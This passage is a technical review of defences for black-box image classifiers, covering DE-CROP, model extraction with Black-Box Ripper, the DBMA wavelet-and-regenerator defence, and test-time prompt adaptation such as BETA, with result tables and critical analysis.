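| Stability loss alone | 20.6 | 4.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| With weight penalty, cropping and flipping | 29.8 | 9.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| With boundary images as well | 31.6 | 7.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| With boundary and interpolated images | 48.8 | 22.0 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
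| With the discriminator as well | 54.0 | 26.0 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Full DE-CROP | 57.6 | 27.2 | 9.2 | 2.2 |

The interpolated images made the largest difference. The boundary images did little by themselves but were useful for making the interpolated ones. When Nayak and colleagues instead mixed the scores of two random images from the same class, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 fell from 27.2% to 20.3%.

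DE-CROP's 27.2% at a radius of 0.25 is a clear gain, but its 9.2% at 0.5 is no better than the 10% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class. With the whole training set and the best noise level for each radius, Salman and colleagues certified 56% and 41% at these radii. The shortage of images therefore still reduces certified accuracy substantially.

A public diffusion model certified 45.2% at a radius of 0.5 with the same type of classifier and no training by the customer. It was trained on the full CIFAR-10 training set, so the comparison is fair only for customers whose images resemble a public collection. DE-CROP makes more sense for a clinic with unusual scans, although Nayak and colleagues tested it only on everyday subjects. DE-CROP also beat ordinary denoised smoothing on their other dataset, Mini-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), with 10% of the training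 images. On CIFAR-10, its advantage shrank as the share of training images used rose from 1% to 100%.

### DE-CROP without access to the model

A customer who can only query the classifier cannot see its gradients or the internal features that two of the losses use. Nayak and colleagues get substitutes for both from a surrogate model, which they extract with a method called Black-Box Ripper.

*Black-Box Ripper* (Bărbălău, Cosma and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for copying a model without its training images. The copier first trains an image generator on a proxy dataset whose images and classes differ from those the hidden model was trained on. An evolutionary search then looks for generated images that the hidden model scores highly for a chosen class. The copier trains the surrogate on these images and the hidden model's outputs. The method needs class probabilities, so it wouldn't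 work on a service that returns only labels.

The customer trains the denoiser with the surrogate but counts votes from the real classifier, so the certificates cover the real pipeline. Nayak and colleagues tested this with AlexNet, an older and simpler network, as the hidden model and either a ResNet-18 or a half-size AlexNet as the surrogate. They report the results only in a graph, for radii of 0 and 0.25, and describe the loss compared with full access as marginal for both surrogates. The figures in the table above are for ResNet-110, so they aren't the full-access baseline for this test.

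This is better than the result of Salman and colleagues, whose denoisers lost 11 points on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 when they had to rely on surrogates. An extracted surrogate may imitate the target better than one trained separately. But a denoiser trained on 500 images also has less certified accuracy to lose, so the small gap doesn't show that the surrogate's gradients were accurate.

A customer with many suitable images could use extraction to replace the service. *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* describes training a copy with 20 million queries, which would cost about $20,000 at a tenth of a cent each. The copy of a ResNet-34 was 93.01% accurate when the queries were real CIFAR-10 images and 89.07% accurate when they came from a similar collection, CIFAR-10.1, compared with 93.15% for the original. The method then smooths the copy, so its certificates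 are useful only if the copy makes all later decisions.

Black-Box Ripper also makes the shortage of images less of a problem than DE-CROP assumes. Its generator can produce as many synthetic images as the customer wants. DE-CROP uses these images only to train the surrogate, but the customer could also use them to train the defence.

### A defence built from synthetic images

*Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022; revised 2024) took this step with a method called DBMA. The customer runs Black-Box Ripper on the service and keeps both the surrogate and the synthetic images. "Data-free" means only that the method doesn't use the hidden model's own training images; the generator still has to learn from a proxy collection. Choi and colleagues' text-to-image method also avoids training images, but it relies on a large public model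 and the names of the classes.

DBMA applies two transformations to each image before it reaches the service. A wavelet filter removes most of the image's fine detail, where attacks do much of their damage, and a neural network called the regenerator then restores some of what the filter removed.

In the main experiments, the hidden model was an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the defender's surrogate was a ResNet-18. The attacker used Black-Box Ripper to copy the whole defended pipeline, including the filter and the regenerator, into either an AlexNet or a half-size AlexNet. The attacker then computed adversarial examples on the copy, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and submitted them to the pipeline.

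### Splitting an image into coarse and fine parts

A wavelet transform rewrites an image as a small, coarse version of itself plus the details needed to rebuild the original. The simplest kind, the Haar wavelet, works on blocks of two by two pixels. Take a block with 0.8 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.4 and 0.2 in the bottom row. The transform replaces these values with four others:

- the average, 0.5
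- a left–right difference, 0.1
- a top–bottom difference, 0.2
- a diagonal difference, 0

Adding and subtracting these numbers recovers each pixel exactly. The top left pixel, for example, is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 = 0.8. The averages from all the blocks form a picture of half the width and height, and the differences are called detail coefficients. DBMA applies the transform again to the half-size picture, which turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 by 8 colour picture (192 values) and 2,880 detail coefficients. Nayak and colleagues used Daubechies wavelets, a family that includes the Haar wavelet and smoother versions with overlapping blocks.

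The filter keeps the whole coarse picture and the largest k% of the detail coefficients, sets the rest to zero, and rebuilds the image. When k is 16, it keeps about 460 of the 2,880 detail coefficients.

Keeping the largest coefficients makes sense because the attack can change each one only slightly. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.03, they can change each Haar coefficient, on the scale used above, by at most the same amount. That is at most about 10% of a strong edge's coefficient of 0.3, but a coefficient of 0.02 may come entirely from the attack. Deleting small coefficients therefore removes much of the attack but few strong edges.

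The experiments support this choice. Accuracy on clean images was 77.92% when the filter kept the largest 16% of coefficients, compared with 42.58% for a random 16% and 31.25% for the smallest 16%. The smallest coefficients added almost nothing, since the coarse picture alone gave 31.19%. In the full pipeline, two other wavelet families performed about as well as the Daubechies family. A Fourier filter, which removes high frequencies equally across the whole image, did much worse. With the half-size AlexNet as the attacker's copy, the pipeline's accuracy under AutoAttack was 35.47% with the Fourier filter and 50.63% with the wavelet filter.

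### Choosing how much detail to keep

Keeping more detail helps the service recognise clean images but also lets more of the attack through. To choose k, the defender computes an adversarial version of each synthetic image on the surrogate. They then filter both versions at every k from 1 to 50 and send them to the real service. Two shares summarise the answers:

- C(k), the share of clean images that keep their original label after filtering
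- A(k), the share of attacked images that get the clean image's label after filtering

The sum C(k) + A(k) rises quickly, then flattens. Nayak and colleagues choose the point where an extra percentage point of detail adds almost nothing, which was 16% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on SVHN, the set of house-number photographs. They don't define how flat the curve must be, so the choice involves some judgement. The pseudocode in their supplement gives a different rule, based only on the attacked images. That rule could select a smaller k, because A(k) peaks and then declines, whereas C(k) keeps rising. Anyone repeating the experiment should use the sum, since it produced the 16%.

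This step uses the surrogate only to create attacks and takes every label from the service, so it measures how the filter affects the real target. It needs no scores or human labels. But each image takes 100 queries to test 50 values of k on two versions, plus one for the original label. With 10,000 synthetic images, that is about a million queries, or about $1,000 at a tenth of a cent each. A customer could save most of this by testing fewer values of k.

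### The regenerator and its three losses

The regenerator R is a U-Net that takes the filtered image and produces a full one. The defender trains it on synthetic images, using gradients from the surrogate s. Let x be a clean synthetic image, u the filtered version of x, and v the filtered version of its adversarial counterpart. The loss is

L = −cos( s(R(u)), s(x) ) + KL( p(R(v)), p(R(u)) ) + ‖R(u) − x‖₁ + ‖R(v) − x‖₁

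where s gives raw scores, p gives the surrogate's class probabilities, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute pixel differences. The cosine term rewards R when the surrogate's scores for the rebuilt clean image match those for the original. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two lists of probabilities are. It is zero when they are identical, so this term asks the surrogate to respond in the same way to the clean and attacked versions. The last two terms make up the pixel loss, which asks both rebuilt images to look like the original.

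Nayak and colleagues trained regenerators with different combinations of these losses. The table gives accuracy in percent on CIFAR-10.

| Losses | Clean images | AutoAttack, half-size AlexNet copy | AutoAttack, AlexNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only, no regenerator | 77.92 | 34.02 | 21.34 |
| Cosine | 78.96 | 33.81 | 21.81 |
| Pixel | 78.85 | 35.51 | 23.77 |
| Divergence | 9.82 | 8.98 | 8.98 |
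| Cosine and pixel | 79.75 | 34.64 | 23.59 |
| Cosine and divergence | 62.06 | 43.05 | 32.26 |
| Divergence and pixel | 65.94 | 46.14 | 38.26 |
| All three | 73.77 | 50.63 | 40.56 |

With the divergence loss alone, clean accuracy falls to 9.82%, because a constant output reduces that loss to zero. If R turns every input into the same grey square, the surrogate gives the same probabilities for the clean and attacked versions, and the service gives every image the same label, which is right for about one in ten. This regenerator's output was probably not quite constant, since accuracy under PGD (projected gradient descent) was lower, at about 6.5%.

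The other two losses prevent this collapse by tying the output to the original image, but they add little robustness. The cosine loss never uses attacked images. The pixel loss does, but an attack changes each value by at most 0.03, so the loss stays small even if R leaves the attack in place. The divergence loss penalises the same small change heavily if it alters the surrogate's answer.

The divergence loss thus resembles adversarial training in which only the regenerator R learns. Unlike in adversarial training, though, the defender doesn't update the attacks as R improves. The defender computes them on the surrogate alone, without the filter or R, so R learns to undo attacks on an undefended model.

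The regenerator also makes the cut-off matter less. The next table shows results for several values of k, with an AlexNet as the attacker's copy.

| Detail kept | Clean, filter only | AutoAttack, filter only | Clean, with regenerator | AutoAttack, with regenerator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 42.75 | 15.80 | 56.08 | 30.55 |
| 4% | 59.14 | 25.08 | 65.82 | 38.26 |
| 8% | 69.89 | 27.73 | 70.37 | 41.08 |
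| 16% | 77.92 | 21.34 | 73.77 | 40.56 |
| 50% | 82.58 | 10.44 | 75.19 | 25.41 |

With the regenerator, 8% and 16% give almost the same accuracy under attack, but 16% gives better accuracy on clean images. When the filter removes nearly everything, the regenerator also improves clean accuracy. At 16% and above, it lowers clean accuracy but increases robustness.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

Nayak and colleagues compared DBMA with two defences that need no training. Stochastic input transformation (SIT) applies random changes to each image, and random distortion over grids (RDG) drops and displaces pixels. The table gives accuracy in percent, with AlexNet as the hidden model.

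| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | AutoAttack, half-size copy | AutoAttack, AlexNet copy | SVHN, clean | AutoAttack, half-size copy | AutoAttack, AlexNet copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.58 | 11.65 | 8.55 | 94.49 | 46.79 | 40.16 |
| SIT | 51.16 | 29.08 | 26.23 | 68.72 | 50.57 | 47.63 |
| RDG | 67.58 | 29.64 | 24.01 | 92.68 | 58.35 | 53.79 |
| Filter only | 77.92 | 34.02 | 21.34 | 94.21 | 58.47 | 51.49 |
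| Regenerator only | 77.03 | 37.16 | 22.40 | – | – | – |
| Full DBMA | 73.77 | 50.63 | 40.56 | 90.91 | 71.71 | 66.18 |

DBMA had the highest accuracy under attack in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 39 points against the half-size copy and by 32 against the AlexNet copy, while clean accuracy fell by about 9 points. The filter and the regenerator gave about the same protection when used alone, and considerably more when used together.

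On SVHN, DBMA raised accuracy under attack by about 25 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 3.6. However, these attacks were weaker, with a limit of 4/255, and the undefended model already withstood more than 40% of them. The filter alone is a good option here because it raised accuracy under attack by more than 11 points and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.28.

PGD lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack in every test. On CIFAR-10, DBMA's accuracy under PGD was 42.71% when the attack used the half-size copy and 31.72% when it used the AlexNet copy. AutoAttack is usually the more demanding test when the attacker has the target's weights, but here it had access only to a copy. It may stop once the copy narrowly misclassifies the image, while PGD keeps pushing the image further across the boundary, which could make its examples transfer better. The PGD figures are the better measure of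 DBMA against transfer attacks.

### Better copies and a larger target

DBMA's accuracy depends heavily on which network the attacker uses as a copy. With a ResNet-18, it fell to 29.48% under AutoAttack and 21.93% under PGD, about half its accuracy with the half-size AlexNet. Nayak and colleagues explain that larger networks make more accurate copies, which provide better gradients.

The defender's choice of surrogate mattered much less. When the attacker used the half-size copy, accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.63% with a ResNet-18 as the defender's surrogate, 48.5% with an AlexNet and 47.83% with a half-size AlexNet. Sharing the hidden model's architecture gave the surrogate no visible advantage. Nayak and colleagues advise the defender to use a surrogate with more capacity than the attacker's, but the defender can't limit the size of the attacker's network.

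Accuracy under attack also depends on the extraction method. When the attacker used DFMS-HL, which needs only labels, with an AlexNet copy, accuracy was 24.94% under PGD and 32.57% under AutoAttack, compared with 40.56% under AutoAttack for Black-Box Ripper. An attacker who used *Data-Free Model Extraction*, which needs no proxy images, did worse, leaving accuracy under AutoAttack at 55.04%. The strongest of the three methods needed the least information from each answer, so the advertising site couldn't rely on hiding the service's scores.

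A defender can also extract the surrogate with DFMS-HL. DBMA then had 72.45% clean accuracy and 51.0% accuracy under AutoAttack against the half-size copy made with Black-Box Ripper. These figures are nearly the same as before, so a customer whose service returns only labels could still build the defence.

Nayak and colleagues do not report results for a ResNet-18 copy extracted with DFMS-HL. Using ResNet-18 and using DFMS-HL each made the attack stronger, so using both might reduce accuracy further.

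DBMA was also tested on a larger hidden model, ResNet-34, which had 95.66% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. When the defender used a ResNet-18 surrogate and the attacker used an AlexNet copy, DBMA raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.85% to 56.65%. When the defender used AlexNet and the attacker used ResNet-18, it raised accuracy only from 11.82% to 25.11%, and accuracy under PGD was 17.33%. Clean accuracy fell to 88.40% in the first case and 87.06% in the second. The second case is probably closer to what the site would face, because a determined attacker would choose the network that worked best.

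### How common attacks must be for the defence to pay

DBMA adds errors on ordinary images and prevents errors on attacked ones, so its value depends on how often attacks occur. Let q be the share of inputs that somebody has attacked, L the loss of accuracy on clean images and G the gain on attacked ones. If all errors count equally, the defence reduces the total when qG is greater than (1 − q)L, which means

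q > L / (L + G)

For the half-size AlexNet copy, L is 82.58 − 73.77 = 8.81 and G is 50.63 − 11.65 = 38.98. The break-even share is 8.81/47.79, or about 18%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases, using accuracy under AutoAttack. The attacker used Black-Box Ripper except where noted in the table.

| Hidden model and data | Attacker's copy | Loss on clean images | Gain on attacked images | Break-even share |
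|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Half-size AlexNet | 8.81 | 38.98 | 18% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 8.81 | 32.01 | 22% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet, extracted with DFMS-HL | 8.81 | 24.73 | 26% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | AlexNet | 7.26 | 28.80 | 20% |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 8.60 | 13.29 | 39% |
| AlexNet, SVHN | AlexNet | 3.58 | 26.02 | 12% |

Few services receive attacks this often. If the advertising site had the same accuracies and 1,000 uploads a day, DBMA would add about 88 errors on a day without attacks. DBMA would make up for the errors it adds only on days with at least 184 attacked photographs, even against the weakest copy.

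The site might reasonably consider a disguised pistol far worse than a mislabelled lamp. If one error on an attacked image is as bad as 100 errors on ordinary ones, G is multiplied by 100 and the break-even share falls to between 0.2% and 0.3%, or two to three photographs a day. DBMA could then be worthwhile.

On SVHN, the wavelet filter alone lowers clean accuracy so little that it reduces total errors once attacks make up more than about 2% of inputs. Adding the regenerator reduces total errors further only if attacks make up more than about 18% to 20% of inputs. A customer who counts all errors equally and expects only occasional attacks would therefore do better with the filter alone.

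These calculations treat each attacked image as a single attempt, but a seller can try again. If each altered photograph has a 50% chance of fooling the pipeline, and the attempts are independent, a seller with five different pictures of the same pistol has a 97% chance of getting at least one past it.

### What the tests left out

Nayak and colleagues did let the attacker copy the complete pipeline, which is a harder test than attacking a copy of the undefended model.

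It is still only a transfer attack, and its strength depends on the quality of the copy. Nayak and colleagues do not report how accurate the attackers' copies were. DBMA may remove much of the adversarial alteration, or it may mainly make the pipeline harder to copy. In the second case, an attacker with more queries or a better extraction method could restore much of the attack's success. The strong results for the ResNet-18 copy and for DFMS-HL fit that explanation but don't prove it. Nayak and colleagues also don't report how many queries the attackers used, so it is unclear whether the site could stop them by limiting uploads.

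They did not test attacks that query the pipeline directly to search for an adversarial example. Such attacks don't need an accurate copy, though they may still fail. The diffusion purifier in *ADBM*, for instance, lost almost no accuracy to three query-based attacks, two of which ran for 5,000 search steps. But *Beware the black box* reports tests of nine defences, all older than DBMA, against attackers who adapted to them without seeing the model's internals. Seven of the nine improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

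They also did not test an attacker with full knowledge of the pipeline, although they could have accessed the weights of their hidden models. Such an attack would be fairly easy to run. A small change to an image rarally alters which wavelet coefficients the filter keeps, so the filter has a usable derivative almost everywhere. The regenerator and AlexNet are ordinary networks, and nothing in the pipeline is random. An attacker with the weights could therefore run PGD through the whole system without the approximations that Athalye and colleagues needed for rounding or compression.

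Such an attacker could also choose alterations that the filter does not remove. With a two-level Haar transform, raising or lowering all the pixels in a four-by-four block by the same amount changes only the coarse picture, which the filter always keeps. Only the regenerator could then remove the alteration, but the defender trained it on other kinds of attack.

An attacker with full knowledge can also use any transfer attack, so DBMA's accuracy against such an attacker can be no higher than its lowest transfer result. For the main version, this limit is 21.93%, measured under PGD with the ResNet-18 copy. Athalye and colleagues measured 47%, more than twice as high, for adversarial training of a different network, so a provider who can retrain the model has a better-tested option.

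DBMA has no robustness certificate. A customer could obtain one by applying randomized smoothing to the whole pipeline, but Nayak and colleagues didn't design the filter or the regenerator for the heavy noise this adds, so the votes across noisy copies of an input would probably be too divided to certify much. No independent test of DBMA appears to have been published, so all the evidence for it comes from its designers' transfer attacks.

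## Using a surrogate to improve accuracy on degraded images

Sellers on the advertising site also upload pictures that are blurred, foggy or badly lit, and the service misclassifies many of them even though nobody has tampered with them. Researchers call such damage "corruption". The usual test is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to the ImageNet test images, including noise, blur, snow, low contrast and heavy JPEG compression.

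A customer who wants to correct degraded images before sending them to the classifier cannot get its derivatives, just as when defending against attacks, and can again use a surrogate's derivatives instead. These methods aim to improve accuracy on images damaged by chance, so they offer no robustness certificates and are not tested against attackers.

### Learned prompts for hidden models

One simple correction is a visual prompt, a pattern of pixel values that the customer learns and adds to every image. The idea grew out of attempts to adapt a query-only classifier to a new task. In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) placed a small medical image in the middle of a larger one, learned a pattern for the border, and used groups of the classifier's original labels to represent the new ones. For example, the average score for "tench", "goldfish" and "hammerhead" could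 serve as the score for a diagnosis of autism.

The method learned the pattern from labelled examples, using zeroth-order estimates of the gradient. With ResNet-50 as the hidden model, it recognised autism from maps of brain activity with 70.3% accuracy, compared with 73.0% using true gradients. On Clarifai's content-moderation service, it reached 67.3% accuracy at a cost of $23.04. Always giving the more common answer would have scored about 51%.

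*BlackVIP* (Oh, Hwang and colleagues, 2023) made the pattern depend on the image. A public network summarises each image, and a small decoder turns the summary into a prompt that covers the whole image. The customer trains only about 9,000 parameters and estimates each gradient by comparing the service's outputs at two settings of them.

Using 16 labelled images per class, BlackVIP raised the average accuracy of CLIP, a general-purpose classifier, from 57.6% to 64.0% across 14 datasets. Three datasets, of satellite photographs, house numbers and object counting, account for more than four fifths of that gain. On ImageNet, accuracy rose only from 66.7% to 67.1%. BlackVIP's prompts seem to have helped CLIP more with unfamiliar tasks than with ordinary photographs.

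These methods may also work less well on newer services. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally*, tested them on OpenAI's GPT-4o with satellite photographs. GPT-4o was 59.4% accurate without a prompt, 59.1% with the 2020 method, which cost $72 in total, and 60.1% with BlackVIP, which cost $101. Zhang, Cai and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o is too insensitive to small changes in the image for query estimates to find a useful direction.

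The proposed alternative, AReS, queries the service once for each training image, trains a single layer on top of a public network to imitate the answers, and then learns a prompt for that local model. It reached 87.2% accuracy for $0.30. However, the local model makes all the later decisions, so AReS replaces the service instead of improving it. In a similar test with CLIP as the service, local training on the labelled images alone gave 80.1%, and imitating CLIP first raised this to 85.7%. Replacing the service can also lower accuracy. On photographs of food, AReS was 68.8% accurate, compared with 85.9% for CLIP without any prompt.

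### A preprocessor for a text-recognition engine

A surrogate can instead be used to train a preprocessor that stays in front of the original service. *Unknown-box Approximation to Improve Optical Character Recognition Performance* (Randika, Ray and colleagues, 2021) did this for two engines that read text from images, Tesseract and EasyOCR. These engines return a string of characters, which has no derivative even in principle.

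Their method alternates between training an imitator and training the preprocessor. For each image, it adds faint noise to the preprocessor's output, sends the noisy copies to the engine, and trains the imitator to produce the same text. It then freezes the imitator and uses its gradients to adjust the preprocessor so that the imitator outputs the correct text. Another loss term favours white pixels, which removes shadows and background clutter. After training, the customer discards the imitator.

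This schedule addresses two weaknesses of an ordinary surrogate. The surrogate keeps learning from the images the preprocessor currently produces, including the unnatural ones from early in training. The noise also makes it match both the engine's answers on those images and how those answers respond to small changes, which should bring its gradients closer to the ones the customer needs.

The table shows the percentage of words that each engine read correctly. The third column of figures is for a preprocessor trained with query-estimated gradients, and the last column is for one trained on the other engine.

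| Engine and images | No preprocessor | Trained through an imitator | Trained with estimated gradients | Trained on the other engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract, shop receipts | 54.5 | 83.4 | 69.2 | 60.9 |
| Tesseract, synthetic words | 18.5 | 64.9 | 27.8 | 21.6 |
| EasyOCR, shop receipts | 29.7 | 68.0 | 46.6 | 40.4 |
| EasyOCR, synthetic words | 44.8 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 47.1 |

Training with the surrogate gave better results than training with query estimates in every case, and it took 19 hours instead of 79. The query method used only ten noisy copies per image, so more queries might have narrowed the gap in results. Both methods needed the correct text for every training image, and the surrogate also needed the position of each word.

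The last column suggests that surrogates transfer poorly between engines. A preprocessor trained on one engine helped the other, but only 7% to 28% as much as one trained on the engine being tested. Randika and colleagues conclude that their preprocessors add details suited to a particular engine. *Learning Instance-Specific Parameters of Black-Box Models Using Differentiable Surrogates* (2024) reuses the alternating schedule with a different surrogate network.

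### Steering a service with a small local model

All these methods learn from labelled examples before the customer starts using them. The advertising site may have no labels for its blurred pictures, and the kind of damage may change from day to day. In April 2026, Zhang, Niu and colleagues proposed BETA (Black-box Efficient Test-time Adaptation), which learns a prompt from unlabelled images as they arrive and queries the service only once per image. BETA requires the service to return a probability for every class.

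BETA uses a small public classifier as its surrogate, which the paper calls a steering model. It processes uploads in batches, as follows.

1. Add the current prompt to each image. The prompt is a border 16 pixels wide, with 39,936 adjustable values.
2. Send each prompted image to the service and record its probabilities, p_B.
3. Run the surrogate on the same prompted images to get its probabilities, p_S.
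4. Mix the two predictions, with α usually set to 0.4: p_H = α·p_S + (1 − α)·p_B
5. Adjust the prompt by one gradient step that makes the mixed prediction more confident.

The measure of confidence is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class is equally likely. Classifiers tend to be less certain about degraded images, so lowering the entropy often improves accuracy, but it can also make a wrong answer more confident.

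The gradient in the last step passes only through the surrogate. Changing the prompt also changes p_B, but the customer can't calculate how, so BETA treats p_B as constant.

### What the mixed prediction adds

The service's answers still affect the gradient, because they appear inside the logarithm. Substituting the definition of p_H into its entropy gives

H(p_H) = −α Σ p_S ln p_H − (1 − α) Σ p_B ln p_H

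where each sum runs over the classes. For any prediction p, −Σ p ln p_H equals H(p) plus KL(p, p_H), the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p from the mixture. Applying this to both sums gives

H(p_H) = α·H(p_S) + (1 − α)·H(p_B) + JS

JS = α·KL(p_S, p_H) + (1 − α)·KL(p_B, p_H)

JS is the weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ more. With p_B held constant, the middle term has no gradient, so BETA in effect makes the surrogate more confident while penalising disagreement with the service.

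Suppose there are two classes, pistol and hair dryer. The surrogate gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the service gives 0.3 and 0.7. With α at 0.4, the mixture is (0.54, 0.46). Its entropy is 0.690, made up of 0.130 from the surrogate, 0.367 from the service and 0.193 from disagreement.

The service also strongly restrains the surrogate in this example. If the prompt slightly raises the surrogate's probability for "pistol", the surrogate's entropy term falls at a rate of 0.879 and the disagreement term rises at a rate of 0.815. Their sum falls at a rate of 0.064, so the step still favours "pistol", but less than a tenth as strongly as it would without the service.

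The disagreement term makes the step favour whichever class leads in the mixture. This is a milder effect than Zhang, Niu and colleagues describe, since they write that the term makes the two models agree before the prompt changes. If the surrogate had given "pistol" only 0.7, the mixture would have been 0.46 for "pistol" and 0.54 for "hair dryer", and the step would have favoured "hair dryer", the service's answer.

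### Results on ImageNet-C and Clarifai

The main test used ImageNet-C at its highest severity. The hidden model was ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, and the surrogate was ViT-S/16, a smaller version with 22 million.

| Method | Queries per image | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Service alone | 1 | 55.5 |
| Refining the outputs (LAME) | 1 | 54.1 |
| Prompts learned from query estimates, three versions | 16 | 54.5 to 56.0 |
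| Averaging over altered copies | 64 | 55.6 |
| Diffusion model (DDA) | 2 | 56.9 |
| BETA | 1 | 62.6 |
| Best method with full access (ETA) | – | 65.8 |

BETA raised accuracy by 7.1 points, about two thirds of the improvement possible with full access to the model. With a larger hidden model, ViT-L/16, it raised accuracy by 4.0 points, from 61.1% to 65.1%.

The results varied widely with the kind of damage. BETA raised accuracy by 20.8 points on low-contrast images and 16.6 on images with a frosted-glass blur, but by only 0.4 on fog. DDA did better than BETA on all three kinds of random noise, with about 65% accuracy against 61%, as one might expect of a diffusion model. On fog, however, DDA lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 45.0%. A site whose images mainly have sensor noise might therefore prefer a denoiser such as DDA, if it can accept nearly 13 seconds of processing per image.

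Low-contrast images also produced the clearest failures of the query-estimated prompts. The service alone was 32.6% accurate on these images, and the three versions of the prompts reduced this to 26.8%, 12.7% and 4.1%. They minimised the entropy of the service's own predictions, which a prompt can do by hiding the picture's content and making the service give confident wrong answers.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues report that BETA raised the accuracy of Clarifai's commercial service on low-contrast images by 5.2 points for $0.40, while a query-estimated prompt needed over $100 for a similar gain. But $0.40 pays for only about 120 images, so the gain amounts to about six images, and an appendix to the paper describes BETA as only matching the unadapted service at about 120 images. A larger test, which spent $5 on about 1,560 images for each of the 15 kinds of damage, is more convincing. Average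 accuracy rose from 44.3% to 54.7%.

### How much the local model contributes

Some of BETA's gain may come from the surrogate's own answers. The algorithm lets the customer use either the service's top label or the mixture's as the final answer. In one experiment, Zhang, Niu and colleagues mixed the predictions without changing the images, and accuracy fell from 55.5% to 54.2%. The final answers must have come from the mixture, since the service's labels couldn't have changed. None of the reported comparisons gives the accuracy of the service alone on prompted images, so they don't show how much the prompt helps the service.

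BETA also adapts the surrogate by adjusting its normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network. Zhang, Niu and colleagues argue that the surrogate is too weak to explain the results, because even after full adaptation it remains much less accurate than the hidden model. That is true of the larger hidden model but not of ViT-B/16. The surrogate starts at 39.5% accuracy, and an existing adaptation method called SAR raises it to 57.4%, above the service's 55.5%. A customer could have run the adapted surrogate without querying the service and gotten better accuracy than with any of the query-only methods compared with BETA in the table.

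Simple averaging does not account for the whole gain. Adapting the surrogate separately and then combining its predictions with the service's gave 57.1% accuracy. Learning a prompt for the surrogate alone before combining the predictions gave 54.7%. BETA reached 62.6%, so using the service's answers while learning the prompt seems to help. The paper does not test combining the service with a surrogate adapted by SAR, which would be a fairer comparison.

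The method also needs two safeguards against learning a harmful prompt. A filter ignores images on which the surrogate is almost completely uncertain and gives more weight to those on which it is confident. A regularization term penalises prompts that move the surrogate's prediction far from its prediction without a prompt.

| Version of BETA | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Neither safeguard | 51.6 |
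| Regularization only | 59.7 |
| Filter only | 60.2 |
| Both | 62.6 |

With neither the filter nor regularization, BETA was less accurate than the service alone. Judging by average accuracy, the filter seems nearly enough by itself, but without regularization, accuracy on low-contrast images fell to almost zero after about 400 batches. Regularization therefore matters more than the averages suggest, because a site running such a system would have no labels with which to detect the failure.

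The choice of surrogate also affects the gain. BETA reached 58.2% accuracy with a six-million-parameter transformer that was only 21.4% accurate by itself, and 60.8% with a ResNet-50, so the surrogate does not need to share the service's design. For unusual images, Zhang, Niu and colleagues built a surrogate from a public CLIP model and the names of the classes. This raised accuracy on satellite photographs from 42.0% to 53.3%. On skin lesions, with a medical model as the service, accuracy rose only from 60.9% to 62.1%.

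### Unrelated gradients and useful surrogates

BETA mixes the two models' predictions because the surrogate's gradients alone did not approximate the hidden model's. For this analysis, the researchers gave themselves full access to the hidden models. They calculated the gradient of each model's entropy with respect to the prompt, and found an average cosine of about 0.0006 between the surrogate's gradient and the hidden model's. Two random vectors of 39,936 values typically have a cosine of about 0.005, positive or negative, so the surrogate's gradient was no better aligned than a random one. The three transformers in this test share the same basic design and differ mainly in size.

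Zhang, Niu and colleagues then compared BETA's gradient with the ideal one, which would pass through both models. They chose a mixing weight at which the ideal gradient was reasonably close both to BETA's gradient and to the hidden model's. This does not show that BETA's gradient helps the hidden model, because two gradients can each be close to a third without being close to each other. For example, two perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their sum, but a cosine of zero with each other.

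The near-zero cosine is hard to reconcile with Salman and colleagues' results on ImageNet, where denoisers trained on surrogates worked almost as well as those trained with the real classifier. In *Transferable Recognition-Aware Image Processing*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2019) found similar transfer for networks that sharpen, denoise or repair images. They trained each network with the loss of one ImageNet classifier and tested its output on others. When the networks sharpened low-resolution images, 58% to 93% of the accuracy gain carried over to a different classifier.

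They also tested the sharpening network on Clarifai. Ten volunteers found Clarifai's label satisfactory for 55.3% of pictures after the network sharpened them, compared with 40.1% after ordinary sharpening. The test covered only 100 pictures whose two versions Clarifai had labeled differently, so the improvement over all pictures would be smaller.

Their explanation concerns decision boundaries. They took sharpened pictures that two classifiers had mislabelled in the same way, and moved them in the direction given by the network trained on one of the classifiers. The label changed after an average distance of 14.1 for the classifier used in training and 16.5 for the other, compared with about 34 for both in a random direction. A change large enough to correct one classifier's answer therefore often comes close to correcting the other's, even if their gradients at the starting point differ.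 Liu, Chen and colleagues had noticed the same combination of perpendicular gradients and similar boundaries in their work on attacks.

Other evidence suggests that similar gradients help attacks transfer but are not essential. *Orthogonal Deep Models As Defense Against Black-Box Attacks* found that, among networks of similar design, attacks transferred less well as gradients became less similar. But in *FlyHack* (2026), a study of models of the fly's visual system, half of the attacks still transferred between small comparison networks with an average gradient cosine of −0.08, though this result comes from only six pairings of networks.

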